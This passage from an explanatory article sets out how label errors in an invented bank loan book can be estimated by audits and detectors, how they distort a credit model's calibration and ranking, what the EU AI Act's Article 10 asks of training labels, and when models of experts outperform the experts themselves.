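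Checking labels is expensive, so an audit covers a sample. Dong, Saar-Tsechansky and Geva (2021) observe in *A Machine Learning Framework Towards Transparency in Experts' Decision Quality* that a panel of physicians could establish the right diagnosis for a patient, but that this usually costs too much to do for even a small fraction of each doctor's cases.

### From the samples to *a* and *b*

Suppose the audit of the loan book gives these results:

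| | Loans in the book | Reviewed | Wrong labels found | Share wrong | 95% interval | Estimated wrong labels in the book |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded as default | 1,400 | 400 | 128 | 32% | 27.4% to 36.6% | 448 |
| Recorded as repaid | 8,600 | 400 | 2 | 0.5% | 0.06% to 1.8% | 43 |

The auditor still has to convert the shares in the table into *a* and *b*, which are shares of the truly good and truly bad loans. This requires correcting the recorded counts for the estimated errors. Subtracting the 448 false defaults from the 1,400 recorded leaves 952 true ones, and adding the 43 missed defaults makes 995. The other 9,005 loans were good. So *a* is 448 out of 9,005, or 5.0%, and *b* is 43 out of 995, or 4.3%. Both are close to the true 5%, and the estimated default rate is 10%, compared with 14% in the records.

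An estimated 491 of the 10,000 loans, or 4.9%, are labeled wrong. Pooling the samples would give 130 errors in 800 files, or 16%, which is too high because recorded defaults make up half the sample but only 14% of the book.

The estimate of *a* is fairly precise. Repeating the calculation with the ends of the interval for false defaults gives 4.3% to 5.6%. The range for *b* is 0.5% to 14%, because that estimate depends on only two missed defaults in the sample. Each one represents 21.5 loans in the book, while each false default represents only 3.5. If the reviewers had found one missed default, the estimate of *b* would have been 2.2%, and if they had found three, it would have been 6.3%. The small number of true defaults adds to the uncertainty, since a difference of 20 loans changes the rate by about two percentage points among 995 bad loans but hardly at all among 9,005 good ones.

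To estimate *b* to within about two percentage points, reviewers would have to read about 3,000 of the 8,600 files. An auditor could instead concentrate on repaid loans that look suspicious. Suppose reviewers check all 600 repaid loans with a history of late payment and find 40 missed defaults, then check 400 of the remaining 8,000 and find none. Finding none in 400 is still compatible with a rate as high as 0.9%, or 73 more missed defaults. The range for *b* narrows to between 4% and 11%, but this takes 1,000 reviews.

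If the estimate of false defaults is right, the true default rate lies between about 9.6% and 11.1%, even with *b* anywhere from 0.5% to 14%. That is precise enough for a bank, but a fraud office that mainly wants to know how much fraud it misses needs a narrower range for *b*.

The same audit can show whether errors are random. If false defaults are equally common at ten branches of equal size, each branch should contribute about 13 of the 128. If they all come from one branch that credits payments late, as in the earlier example, that branch will supply about 156 of the 400 recorded defaults in the sample. An auditor who reports only the overall *a* will miss this pattern.

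### When the reviewers are wrong too

These estimates assume that the reviewers end up with the right answer. Suppose instead that three reviewers each misjudge 10% of loans, good or bad, and the majority decides. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least two are wrong about the same loan is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028,

or 2.8%. That sounds tolerable, and for the recorded defaults it is, because the reviewers would report about 132 false ones instead of 128. But 2.8% of the 398 good loans in the other sample is 11 loans. The reviewers would report 13 missed defaults instead of 2, and the estimate of *b* would jump from 4% to 23%. When the errors are rare, the reviewers must be much more accurate than the records they are checking.

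If the three reviewers share their mistakes, like the loan officers who used the same manual, the majority is still wrong 10% of the time. Statistics of agreement will not reveal this. A common one is Cohen's kappa, which compares how often two people agree with how often they would agree by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Two reviewers with independent 10% error rates would agree on 82% of the loans. Each would call 18% of the loans defaults, so they would agree on 70.5% by chance alone, and kappa is 0.39. Two reviewers who also have 10% error rates but make exactly the same mistakes would agree on every loan and have a kappa of 1. Low agreement proves that at least one reviewer is wrong, but to catch a shared mistake the bank needs evidence from outside the department, such as the borrower's bank statement.

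With three or more raters per case, it is possible to estimate each rater's accuracy without knowing any true labels. The standard method is a model that Dawid and Skene published in 1979, which gives each rater their own pair of error rates. An algorithm estimates the true labels from the votes, uses those labels to estimate each rater's error rates, and then estimates the labels again, giving more weight to the more accurate raters. It repeats these steps until the estimates settle.

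A simplified case shows why this can work. Suppose each rater is equally accurate on good and bad loans, and let *c* be twice a rater's accuracy minus 1, so *c* is 0 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect rater. If mistakes are independent, raters 1 and 2 agree on a share (1 + *c*₁*c*₂)/2 of the loans. Three raters form three pairs, which give three equations for the three unknown *c* values. For instance, if raters 1 and 2 agree on 86% of loans, 1 and 3 on 77%, and 2 and 3 on 74%, the products of their *c* values are 0.72, 0.54 and 0.48. Then *c*₁² = 0.72 × 0.54 / 0.48 = 0.81, so *c*₁ is 0.9 and rater 1 is right 95% of the time. The same method gives accuracies of 90% for rater 2 and 80% for rater 3.

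These estimates depend on the raters making their mistakes independently. If all three make the same mistakes, every pair agrees on 100% of loans, and the equations give each rater an accuracy of 100%.

### Files with one expert per case

Most institutional files don't allow these calculations because only one expert decided each case. De-Arteaga and colleagues used influence functions on such a file to infer where experts would agree. Dong and colleagues estimate how often each expert is right from a large number of past decisions and a few verified ones.

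The method trains a separate model on each expert's decisions, combines these models into an ensemble, and gives each expert a quality score, which it uses to rank them. It then learns to convert the scores into estimates of accuracy and compares these with a much simpler estimate, the share of each expert's verified decisions that were correct. It uses whichever estimate appears to have the smaller error, or a weighted mix of the two, and relies more on the verified decisions as their number grows. The largest improvement that Dong and colleagues report over the best alternative was 88%, in a test where verified cases were scarce.

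The help is most valuable where few cases have been verified, because a handful of cases alone gives only a rough estimate of accuracy. If a loan officer got 18 of 20 verified decisions right, the officer's true accuracy could be anywhere from 68% to 99%.

Ranking experts is easier than estimating their accuracy, and earlier work by two of the same researchers did it without any verified cases. But a ranking may not be enough for a bank, because the best of ten officers may still be wrong about one loan in ten, and the gap between the best and the worst may be trivial. Dong and colleagues assume that all the experts draw their cases from the same population. If they don't, an officer who handles only struggling small businesses may appear less accurate than a colleague with easy cases. And if the whole department makes the same mistake, the ensemble that helps to judge its members will repeat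 it, so only the verified cases could expose it.

### Using a model to find suspect labels

A developer can look for individual labels that seem improbable given the rest of the data, instead of judging the experts. The best-known method is **confident learning**. It usually starts with cross-validation, which splits the data into parts and predicts the labels in each part with a model trained on the others, so that no label is checked by a model trained on it.

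Suppose the loans recorded as defaults have an average predicted default probability of 45%, and the loans recorded as repaid have an average predicted repayment probability of 91%. The method uses these averages as thresholds. A recorded default with a 96% predicted chance of repayment exceeds the repayment threshold, so the method counts it as a probable error. A loan with a predicted 70% chance of repayment and 30% chance of default is below both thresholds, so the method leaves it out of the count.

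Suppose 900 of the 1,400 recorded defaults clear a threshold, and 300 of those 900 clear the threshold for repayment. The method then applies that one-third share to all 1,400 and estimates that 467 are false defaults. One version flags the 467 recorded defaults with the lowest predicted chance of default.

*Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025) compared confident learning with many other detectors. Each detector ranked the cases from most to least suspect. The researchers assumed that a specialist would check as many cases as there were errors and correct every wrong label found, and they measured the share of wrong labels that remained. On credit-fraud data with 20% of the labels flipped at random, the best detectors missed 11.5% of the wrong labels, and confident learning with cross-validation missed about 36%. Checking the same number of cases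 at random would have missed 80%. In the training set of 1,107 cases, roughly 25 wrong labels would remain with the best detectors and 80 with confident learning.

The detector that Pickler and colleagues recommend needs no cross-validation, tied for best on the fraud data and came near the top on almost every dataset. Neural networks pass over the training data many times and tend to learn general patterns before they memorise individual wrong labels. The detector therefore averages the model's predictions over all these passes and measures how far the recorded label's score falls below the highest score for any other label. Cross-validation may do worse because each of its models trains on fewer cases, and because one model may be systematically more confident than another, which distorts the combined ranking.

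The share of wrong labels that detectors missed varied widely between datasets. The best detector missed 0.15% of the flipped labels on a mushroom dataset and 21% on fetal heart readings. On image collections with real labelling errors, the best detector for each collection missed between 13% and 33% of the errors.

Label errors are likely to be harder to find in loan data than any of these figures suggest, because a borrower's file doesn't determine repayment the way a mushroom's features determine whether it is poisonous. Among borrowers with a true default risk of 4%, the loan book's error rates imply that 56% of recorded defaults are false and 44% are real. Even a model that estimated every borrower's risk exactly could not tell the false defaults from the real ones. The benchmark also lets the specialist stop after checking as many cases as there are errors, but a bank would need an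 audit to know that number.

Systematic error is a more serious obstacle. In the branch that produced all 450 false defaults, 545 of the 1,000 loans are recorded as defaults. If the branch is the only useful feature, a model will predict a 54.5% chance of default for every loan there. The simplest form of confident learning flags every label that differs from the model's prediction. It would flag the branch's 455 loans recorded as repaid, even though 450 of those labels are correct, and it would miss every false default.

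### Calibrating the detector

Detectors also tend to rate labels of the rarer class as less reliable, because models are often underconfident about that class. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (Chibane, George and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a set of text messages that simple keyword rules had labeled as spam or legitimate. About 90% of the messages were legitimate. Before calibration, the five labels that the detector rated least reliable were all "spam", and three of them were correct. After calibration, the five lowest-rated labels included two on spam messages that the rules had labeled legitimate.

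The researchers calibrated models mainly with isotonic regression, which replaces each score with the frequency observed among cases with similar scores and never assigns a lower probability to a higher score. They tested four detectors on 19 datasets with labels from hand-written rules, a more realistic source of error than random flips. For each detector, they removed the least trusted cases, trained a new model on the rest, and measured its loss (the penalty for wrong probabilities) on correctly labeled test data. Calibration lowered the loss on 12 to 15 of the 19 datasets, depending on the detector, and raised it on one to four.

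A few dozen calibration cases were enough to help, and the benefit levelled off in the hundreds. But when the labels of those cases contained the same kinds of error as the training data, the calibrated detectors did about as well as uncalibrated ones. A bank that has carried out an audit can use its 800 carefully checked loans for calibration, although it must weight them to correct for the oversampling of recorded defaults.

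Calibrated detectors in these tests removed cases from common and rare classes at about the same rate. Equal rates would be the wrong target for the loan book, where a good detector should flag recorded defaults far more often because they include 450 of the 500 wrong labels. A developer can use the detector's ranking to decide which files to check first, and a later section covers what to do with the suspect labels. The error rates should come from the random samples, because reviewers who check only flagged files can't learn how many errors the detector missed.

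### What EU law requires of the labels

The EU's AI Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk and regulates the data used to train, validate and test them. Under the current text, on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, developers must have suitable practices for labelling and cleaning data, state their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure, examine the data for bias, and identify gaps that would prevent compliance. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors". A recital, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, makes clear that this requirement covers the labels.

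Article 10 sets no maximum error rate, so an *a* of 5% is not automatically a breach. But a bank that has never sampled its labels would have trouble arguing that they are as free of errors as possible. The auditor's written definition of default would also help the bank meet its duty to state its assumptions.

These rules do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the date for credit scoring from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, after delays in the technical standards for developers. A system already in use before the new date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards, so a bank could keep using an older scoring model without meeting Article 10. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

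## Working out what the model will learn from the errors

Once an audit has estimated *a* and *b*, the bank can predict how the errors will distort a model's scores before it trains one.

### From error rates to predicted risks

Suppose 1,000 loans in the invented loan book look alike on file and have a true default risk of 10%. About 100 of these borrowers default, and the bank records 95 of the defaults. The other 900 repay, but the bank records 45 of them as defaults too. The file therefore shows 140 defaults, or 14%. For any true risk *p*, the same count leads to the formula from the previous section:

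(1 − *b*)*p* + *a*(1 − *p*) = *a* + (1 − *a* − *b*)*p*.

A model fitted to the records learns this rate instead of *p*. Most models that output probabilities are trained to minimise log loss, a penalty that grows as the model gives the recorded label a lower probability. If a share *r* of similar loans have the label "default" and the model scores them all at *q*, the average penalty is

−*r* ln *q* − (1 − *r*) ln(1 − *q*).

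The penalty is lowest when *q* equals *r*, so a model that scored these loans at their true 10% would do worse in training than one that scored them at 14%. *Robust Classification with Noisy Labels Based on Posterior Maximization* (Novello and Tonello, 2025) proves the same result for a wider family of training objectives. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) shows that the formula also holds for each case separately when error rates differ between cases.

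With the loan book's error rates, a model learns these risks:

| True risk | Learned risk |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 2% | 6.8% |
| 10% | 14% |
| 30% | 32% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 77% |
| 100% | 95% |

The errors pull every score towards *a*/(*a* + *b*), which is 50% when the two rates are equal. If the bank missed no defaults but recorded 5% of good loans as defaults, this value would be 100%, so the model would overstate every risk below 100%.

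The distortion is largest, relative to the true risk, for the safest borrowers. The model makes a borrower with a 2% risk look more than three times as risky as they are. In a welfare office with the same error rates, a claim with a 0.5% chance of fraud would score about 5.5%, or about eleven times its true chance.

For safe borrowers, the learned score depends much more on *a* than on *b*. The audit of the loan book narrowed *b* only to between 0.5% and 14%. But for a borrower with a 10% risk, if *a* is 5%, the learned score stays between 13.1% and 14.5% across that whole range.

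### Ranking, calibration and more data

Random errors don't change how the model ranks borrowers by risk, as long as *a* and *b* add up to less than 1. If two borrowers' true risks differ by 10 percentage points, their learned risks differ by 10 × (1 − *a* − *b*) points, which is 9 points in the loan book.

The model's scores are no longer calibrated, since only 10% of loans scored 14% truly default. A bank that meant to refuse everyone with a risk above 15% would also refuse people whose true risk is just over 11%. The formula is linear, so a bank that knows both error rates can reverse it, as a later section explains.

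*Developing Clinical Prediction Models Using Primary Care Electronic Health Record Data* used Dutch patient records to compare several versions of a model that predicts a patient's first cardiovascular event. The versions differed in how they defined an event and treated missing data. Here too, calibration changed substantially between versions, while the models' ability to rank patients stayed essentially the same. The paper attributes the large changes to differences in the share of patients with a recorded event. The study compared defensible definitions rather than known errors, but a model responds to the recorded rate in either case.

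More data doesn't restore calibration. With 1,000 loans at a true risk of 2%, the bank would estimate a default rate of 6.8%, give or take 1.6 percentage points. With 100,000 such loans, it would still estimate 6.8%, but the margin would shrink to 0.16 points, so the bank would be more certain of a wrong estimate. This error is an asymptotic bias, meaning that it remains however large the sample grows. *Estimating Program Participation with Partial Validation* (2025) derives this bias for surveys in which people misreport whether they take part in a public programme.

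The bias also affects what a bank would conclude about the causes of default. Suppose borrowers with steady jobs default 2% of the time and those without default 20% of the time. Not having a steady job then multiplies the odds of default by about 12. In the records, the rates are 6.8% and 23%, so the odds differ by a factor of only about 4. *Inference problems in binary regression model with misclassified responses* (2016) cites earlier work showing that logistic regression gives severely biased estimates when analysts ignore such errors.

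More data does help with ranking. Wrong labels narrow the gap between borrowers and add random variation, so the bank needs more loans to tell which of two similar groups is riskier. At the loan book's error rates, the bank needs about four times as many loans to compare groups with risks near 2% as it would with perfect records.

### When one group has more errors than another

Systematic error can make the model rank borrowers in the wrong order. Suppose the bank lends to two groups of customers and misses 5% of defaults in both. It also wrongly records 10% of the first group's good loans as defaults, compared with 2% of the second group's, perhaps because the first group pays through a slower system.

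| | True risk | *a* | *b* | Learned risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borrower in the first group | 3% | 10% | 5% | 12.6% |
| Borrower in the second group | 10% | 2% | 5% | 11.3% |

The model ranks the 3% borrower as riskier than the 10% borrower. Anyone in the first group with a true risk above about 1.5% would score higher than a 10% borrower in the second group. The order within each group is still correct, so a bank that checked the groups separately would find nothing wrong with the ranking.

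The overall error rate can hide this. If 37.5% of the good loans belong to the first group, *a* for the whole book is still 5%. Training on more loans would only make the model more confident that the first group is risky.

Removing the group column from the training data eliminates the false ranking only if the other columns can't be used to predict the group. The model then applies one average error rate to everyone with the same features. But if the first group lives mostly in certain postcodes, the model can still learn to predict the extra recorded defaults from the postcode.

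Menon and colleagues prove that errors that vary between cases leave the ranking intact if three conditions hold. The error rates must depend only on how risky the case is. Neither rate may rise as the risk moves away from 50% in either direction. And *b* minus *a* must not increase as the risk increases. Experts who mostly make mistakes on hard cases could meet these conditions. A bank that records false defaults mainly for its safest customers would not, because *a* would then be highest far from 50% risk.

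### Memorising single loans

The formula describes a model that averages over similar loans. A flexible model, such as a large neural network, can instead memorize the label of each loan, even when the label is wrong.

In the extreme case, a model memorises the past labels and gives each new applicant the label of the most similar past borrower. Among applicants with a true risk of 2%, about 6.8% would be matched to a recorded default and get a score of 100%, and the rest would get 0%. The average score is still 6.8%, but the overestimate now falls entirely on a few applicants, and 72% of the recorded defaults they are matched to are false. Memorisation can therefore make the ranking less accurate even when the errors are random.

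*An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) measured how long a neural network keeps to the general pattern before it memorises deliberately added wrong labels. With 20% of the labels corrupted, the network predicted the true label for 96% of the corrupted cases after five passes over the data. Accuracy on new cases peaked between the third and sixth passes. Memorisation began around the tenth to twelfth pass, and after 200 passes the network reproduced 96% to 98% of the wrong labels.

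This order does not always hold. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) found that networks learning arithmetic memorised wrong labels faster than correct ones at the start of training. The researchers used full-batch training, in which each update uses the whole dataset, and suggest that this can give wrong labels more influence on the model.

Memorising wrong labels does not always make predictions worse. In *Reason to Rote* (2025), language models trained on sums with some wrong answers first gave the correct answers to those sums, then memorised the wrong ones, and still solved new sums almost perfectly. A model can keep the exact rule for arithmetic alongside a list of exceptions, but loan repayment has no exact rule, so a model can't easily distinguish a mislabelled loan from a real default. But even with photographs of cats and dogs, a fifth of them randomly labelled,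 some of the deeper networks in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (2026) reached their lowest error on new images only after memorising all the random labels.

Banks often use gradient-boosted trees for data in tables. This method builds a series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors left by the earlier ones. A safe borrower wrongly labelled as a defaulter keeps producing a large error, so later trees concentrate on that case. *ITBoost* (2026) identifies this as a central weakness of the method, which cannot distinguish a case that is hard to predict from one with a wrong label.

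### Swapping labels in a real loan file

Maurino tested how much wrong labels damage credit models by swapping labels in the public lending dataset described earlier. Removing incomplete rows left 28,637 loans. Maurino trained the models on 80% of these, with 30% or 50% of the training labels swapped, and left the test labels unchanged.

The results are F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1 and combine precision (the share of predicted defaults that are real) with recall (the share of real defaults that the model finds). Linear discriminant analysis, the best model on clean data, separates defaults from repaid loans with a straight boundary based on the averages of the two classes.

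| Model | Clean labels | 30% swapped | 50% swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.24 |
| Logistic regression | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.001 |
| Random forest (many averaged decision trees) | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.21 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| Naive Bayes (treats features as independent) | 0.42 | 0.004 | 0.30 |

Swapping half the labels at random sets both *a* and *b* to 50%, so every loan has a learned risk of 50% and the labels contain no information. About 22% of the loans in the original file were defaults, so predicting defaults by coin toss would give an F1 of about 0.30. Nearest neighbours and naive Bayes scored almost exactly that. Logistic regression scored nearly zero, which means it found almost none of the real defaults.

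Two other effects probably explain much of the fall at 30%. With *a* and *b* both at 30%, a true risk of 50% still has a learned risk of 50%, so a model that predicts default above 50% should give the same answers as before if it has enough data and can represent the learned risks. But the formula compresses all risks into the range from 30% to 70%. This shrinks differences between borrowers to 40% of their true size, so the model needs at least six times as many loans to estimate them equally well. Logistic regression also fits the learned risks poorly, because its curve approaches 0% and 100% while they level off at 30% and 70%.

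Maurino's experiment swapped labels in both directions, so it does not isolate false defaults. Maurino added the errors with a program called PuckTrick. Its documentation, *Label Noise Injection Utilities*, describes the function for yes-or-no labels as flipping 0 to 1 and 1 to 0 in a chosen share of rows. Most of the errors would still have been false defaults, since most loans were good. If 22% of loans default and 30% of labels are swapped at random, 23% of all loans become false defaults and 7% become missed defaults. False defaults then make up 60% of the recorded defaults, almost twice the share in the invented loan book.

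The size of the fall is also uncertain. When Maurino duplicated 30% of the data instead of swapping labels, the F1 of linear discriminant analysis rose from 0.83 to 0.96. Copying rows adds no information about borrowers, so such a large rise suggests something else differed between the runs. The direction of the effect is more dependable, because all nine of Maurino's models did worse with swapped labels at both levels.

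An earlier test with the same program had a much milder result. In *PuckTrick*, Agostini, Maurino and Spahiu (2025) trained ten kinds of model to predict whether a share price would rise, using artificial data with 30% of the labels wrong. In each of the three years tested, nine of the ten models were at least as accurate as when they trained on the artificial data without added errors. But seven or eight of those nine had exactly the same accuracy in both cases, which suggests they learned little from the labels in either case.

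### Scattered errors and errors that pile up

Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, found that wrong labels did almost no harm at a lower error rate. They trained a model to answer questions about messages, such as which department should handle a support request, by choosing from a list of options. A language model had written the 2,818 training examples and their labels. The researchers replaced some of the training labels with wrong ones and tested the model on 1,065 examples whose labels they did not change.

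| Wrong labels added | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10%, chosen at random | −0.2 points |
| 20%, chosen at random | −3.4 points |
| 40%, chosen at random | −8.7 points |
| 20%, each replaced with an easily confused option | −7.4 points |

Each result comes from a single training run, and the 95% interval for the first result is −1.7 to +1.4 points. The model trained with 10% wrong labels disagreed with the clean model on 8.1% of the test examples, while two clean models that differed only in their random starting point disagreed on 9.5%.

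These results don't show that a bank can ignore a 10% error rate. With twelve options, random errors are spread over eleven wrong answers, so the correct answer remains by far the most common label for its type of message. In the last row of the table, the errors for each answer all go to the same wrong option. Errors in loan labels always do this, because a loan label has only one wrong value. Khan and Misri did not test whether the damage came from the errors sharing one wrong option or from the options being similar. They also chose the confusable options by looking at mistakes on the test examples, which may have made the last row's result look worse than it should.

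The simpler the model, the more its performance fell. A classifier based on short sequences of words and letters lost 19.5 points when 40% of the labels were wrong at random, more than twice the loss of Khan and Misri's model.

Scores also moved towards the middle in the experiment, as the formula predicts. The model's average confidence was 6.6 points above its accuracy with clean labels, 4.6 points below it with 10% wrong labels, and 24.3 points below it with 40% wrong labels. Part of this shift may come from the final step of training, which adjusted the model's confidence using a sample with the same share of wrong labels.

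*Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues, 2022) calculates how many scattered errors a classifier can withstand. If errors are equally likely to land on any of the wrong answers, an ideal classifier keeps its accuracy until the share of wrong labels reaches (*c* − 1)/*c*, where *c* is the number of possible answers. This limit is 90% for ten answers and 50% for two. If the errors for each correct answer all go to the same wrong answer, the limit is 50% however many answers there are.

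### Errors on clear cases

These limits assume that every case with the same true label is equally likely to be mislabeled. Oyen and colleagues also tested errors that depended on a case's features, by training a small neural network on artificial data with ten classes. The most harmful errors were on cases far from the boundary between classes, where the true answer is clear. These errors lowered accuracy significantly even when only 10% or 20% of the labels were wrong.

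Errors on borderline cases do less harm, because the true answer there is uncertain. Menon and colleagues trained a simple linear model to distinguish handwritten sixes from sevens, and made wrong labels more likely for digits that were easy to confuse. Accuracy on clean test labels was 99.6% when almost none of the training labels were wrong, 98.7% when 16% were wrong, and still 94.5% when 30% were wrong.

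Errors on clear cases can also create a false boundary. At the invented branch that credits payments late, *a* is 50%, and most of the mislabelled borrowers were never at serious risk of default. The model learns a risk of 50.9% for a borrower there whose true risk is 2%. At the other nine branches, which have no false defaults, it learns a risk of 1.9% for a borrower whose true risk is 2%, and only 47.5% for one whose true risk is 50%.

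Oyen and colleagues got less dramatic results with real images. They used small photographs in ten classes to test four training methods designed to withstand label errors. With 40% of the labels wrong, errors that depended on each photograph's appearance usually reduced accuracy more than errors that depended only on its class. Accuracy with the appearance-dependent errors was between half a point and eight points lower in eleven of twelve comparisons, but 17 points higher in the twelfth.

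### Removing real false positives

The experiments so far added artificial errors, and most mixed false positives with other mistakes. In *Learning Robust Recommender from Noisy Implicit Feedback*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2021) instead removed false positives that were already in the data. They studied recommender systems, which treat a click or a purchase as a sign that the user liked the item. For example, they counted a purchase as a false positive if the user then rated it below 3 out of 5.

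Researchers trained the same neural network with and without the false positives, then tested both versions only on items that users had liked. They measured the share of those items that appeared in the network's top 20 recommendations. Keeping the false positives lowered that share from 40.4% to 31.6% on a news dataset and from 2.9% to 2.7% on a book dataset, relative falls of 22% and 10%. The version without false positives did better even though it had less training data.

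At first the network fitted the false positives less well than the true positives, but by the end of training it fitted both about equally well. These errors were probably systematic, since people click on misleading headlines and on whatever appears at the top of a page. A network that learns from these clicks will recommend more items of the same kind, and users' clicks on them will add more false positives to the next set of training data.

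## When the model is more accurate than the experts it copies

A model trained on experts' decisions can be more accurate than the experts. A loan officer may have a sensible rule for weighing income against debt but apply it more harshly when tired. Because these lapses are unrelated to the applicants, a model fitted to many of the officer's decisions tends to average them out and keep the rule. Psychologists use the term *judgemental bootstrapping* for replacing an expert with a model of the expert's own judgements. The method works without any record of how the cases turned out.

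### The lens model

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, used an equation called the lens model to work out when the copy should win. It measures accuracy as the correlation between predictions and outcomes, which is 0 for useless predictions and 1 for perfect ones. The expert's accuracy is

*r*ₐ = *G* · *R*ₑ · *R*ₛ + *C* · √(1 − *R*ₑ²) · √(1 − *R*ₛ²).

- *R*ₑ is the predictability of the outcome: the correlation between the outcome and the best weighted sum of the facts in the file.
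- *R*ₛ is the expert's consistency: the correlation between the expert's judgements and the weighted sum of the same facts that best reproduces them.
- *G* is the quality of the expert's rule: the correlation between those two weighted sums.
- *C* is the residual correlation: the correlation between what the first sum fails to explain in the outcome and what the second fails to explain in the judgements.

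*C* is positive if the expert makes good use of information missing from the file, or of combinations of facts that a weighted sum can't express.

The model of the expert is the second weighted sum. It is perfectly consistent, so *R*ₛ becomes 1, the last term disappears, and the model's accuracy is *G* · *R*ₑ.

Suppose a loan officer's rule has a quality of 0.8, the outcome has a predictability of 0.6, and the officer's consistency is 0.8. If *C* is zero, the officer's accuracy is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.8, or 0.384, and the model's is 0.8 × 0.6, or 0.48. If the officer also learns something useful in interviews, so that *C* is 0.3, this adds 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.6, or 0.144, and raises the officer's accuracy to 0.528, above the model's. The two are equally accurate when *C* is 0.2.

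Calling *R*ₛ "consistency" is slightly imprecise, because an expert who followed a complicated rule perfectly would also score below 1. A weighted sum leaves out an expert's lapses, but it would also leave out part of such a rule. A more flexible model could learn the rule, but no model can recover what the officer heard in an interview and never wrote down.

### Twenty-nine psychologists and their models

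Goldberg tested the idea on 29 clinical psychologists, who had each read 11 personality-test scores for each of 861 psychiatric patients and rated how likely the patient was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg found the weighted sum of the scores that best reproduced that psychologist's ratings, then compared both the ratings and the sum with the patients' actual diagnoses.

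| | Accuracy of the ratings | Accuracy of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Average of all 29 psychologists' ratings | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Typical psychologist | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Least accurate | 0.14 | 0.16 |

In 25 of the 29 cases, the model was more accurate than the psychologist it copied. When Goldberg built the models from only 86 patients and tested them on the other 775, they were still more accurate in 72% of the comparisons.

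The gain was small because inconsistency lowered the typical psychologist's accuracy by about 0.07, while the use of patterns that the weighted sum missed raised it by nearly 0.05. These figures come from putting the typical psychologist's values into the equation, with *G* at 0.68, *R*ₑ at 0.46, *R*ₛ at 0.77 and *C* at 0.08. The best possible weighted sum of the scores had an accuracy of 0.46, so the psychologists lost more accuracy through the weights they gave the scores than through inconsistency.

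Averaging all 29 psychologists' ratings worked better than modelling a typical psychologist. Modelling the average brought no further gain, because averaging had already removed much of the inconsistency. But averaging requires 29 people to read every file, whereas a model requires an expert only while it is being built.

### Why crude models do well

Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, cast doubt on how much the expert's particular weights matter. This challenges the lens model's suggestion that the copy succeeds because it extracts the expert's rule. Dawes and Corrigan compared models of judges with weighted sums whose weights were random, except that each fact had to count in the right direction, and with sums that gave every fact the same weight. The figures are average correlations with the outcome.

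| What the judges predicted | Judges | Models of judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Students' grades, judged in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| The same grades, judged in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

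Random weights did about as well overall as the weights inferred from the judges, and equal weights did better than the judges' weights every time. Different weights often produce similar rankings. Suppose one loan officer counts income twice as heavily as savings and another does the reverse. If income and savings are unrelated and measured on comparable scales, the two officers' scores still have a correlation of 0.80.

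Dawes argues that experts are good at choosing the relevant facts and knowing whether each one raises or lowers the prediction, but poor at combining them. Dawes cites a study in which doctors described biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and rated the overall severity of each case. The overall ratings did not predict how long patients survived, but a statistical model that combined the doctors' descriptions did.

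Dawes knew of one published exception. Libby asked 43 loan officers to use five financial ratios to predict which of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. On average, the officers classified 74% of the firms correctly, and models of the officers classified 72% correctly. The result reversed when Goldberg rescaled some of the ratios, which had a few extreme values that distort a weighted sum. After that, 72% of the models beat their officers. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 80% of the firms correctly, more than the average officer or model.

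### Bail judges in New York

These studies gave the judges and the models the same information. Real experts usually know more than the file contains, and the lens model does not settle whether this extra knowledge makes them more accurate than the models. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) examined this question using data on 758,027 people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Judges there decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, and state law requires them to consider only the risk that the defendant will fail to appear in court.

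The researchers trained one model to predict failure to appear and another to predict the judges' decisions. The second model, the "predicted judge", used what was on file, such as the current charge and criminal record, but no data on how defendants behaved after release. Judges should do better than this model if what they see in court improves their decisions more than inconsistency worsens them.

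No one can observe what jailed defendants would have done if released, so the researchers compared lenient and strict judges. These judges saw similar defendants because cases went to whichever judge was on duty. The researchers knew the outcomes of the defendants released by the most lenient fifth of judges, so they started with that group. Then they simulated a stricter policy by jailing the defendants whom the predicted judge was most likely to jail, and compared the results with those of actual stricter judges.

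The second most lenient fifth of judges jailed an extra 6.6% of all defendants and had 9.9% fewer failures to appear. The predicted judge could have achieved the same reduction by jailing an extra 4.7%. If it had jailed as many people as the judges did, it would have reduced failures to appear by 13.4%.

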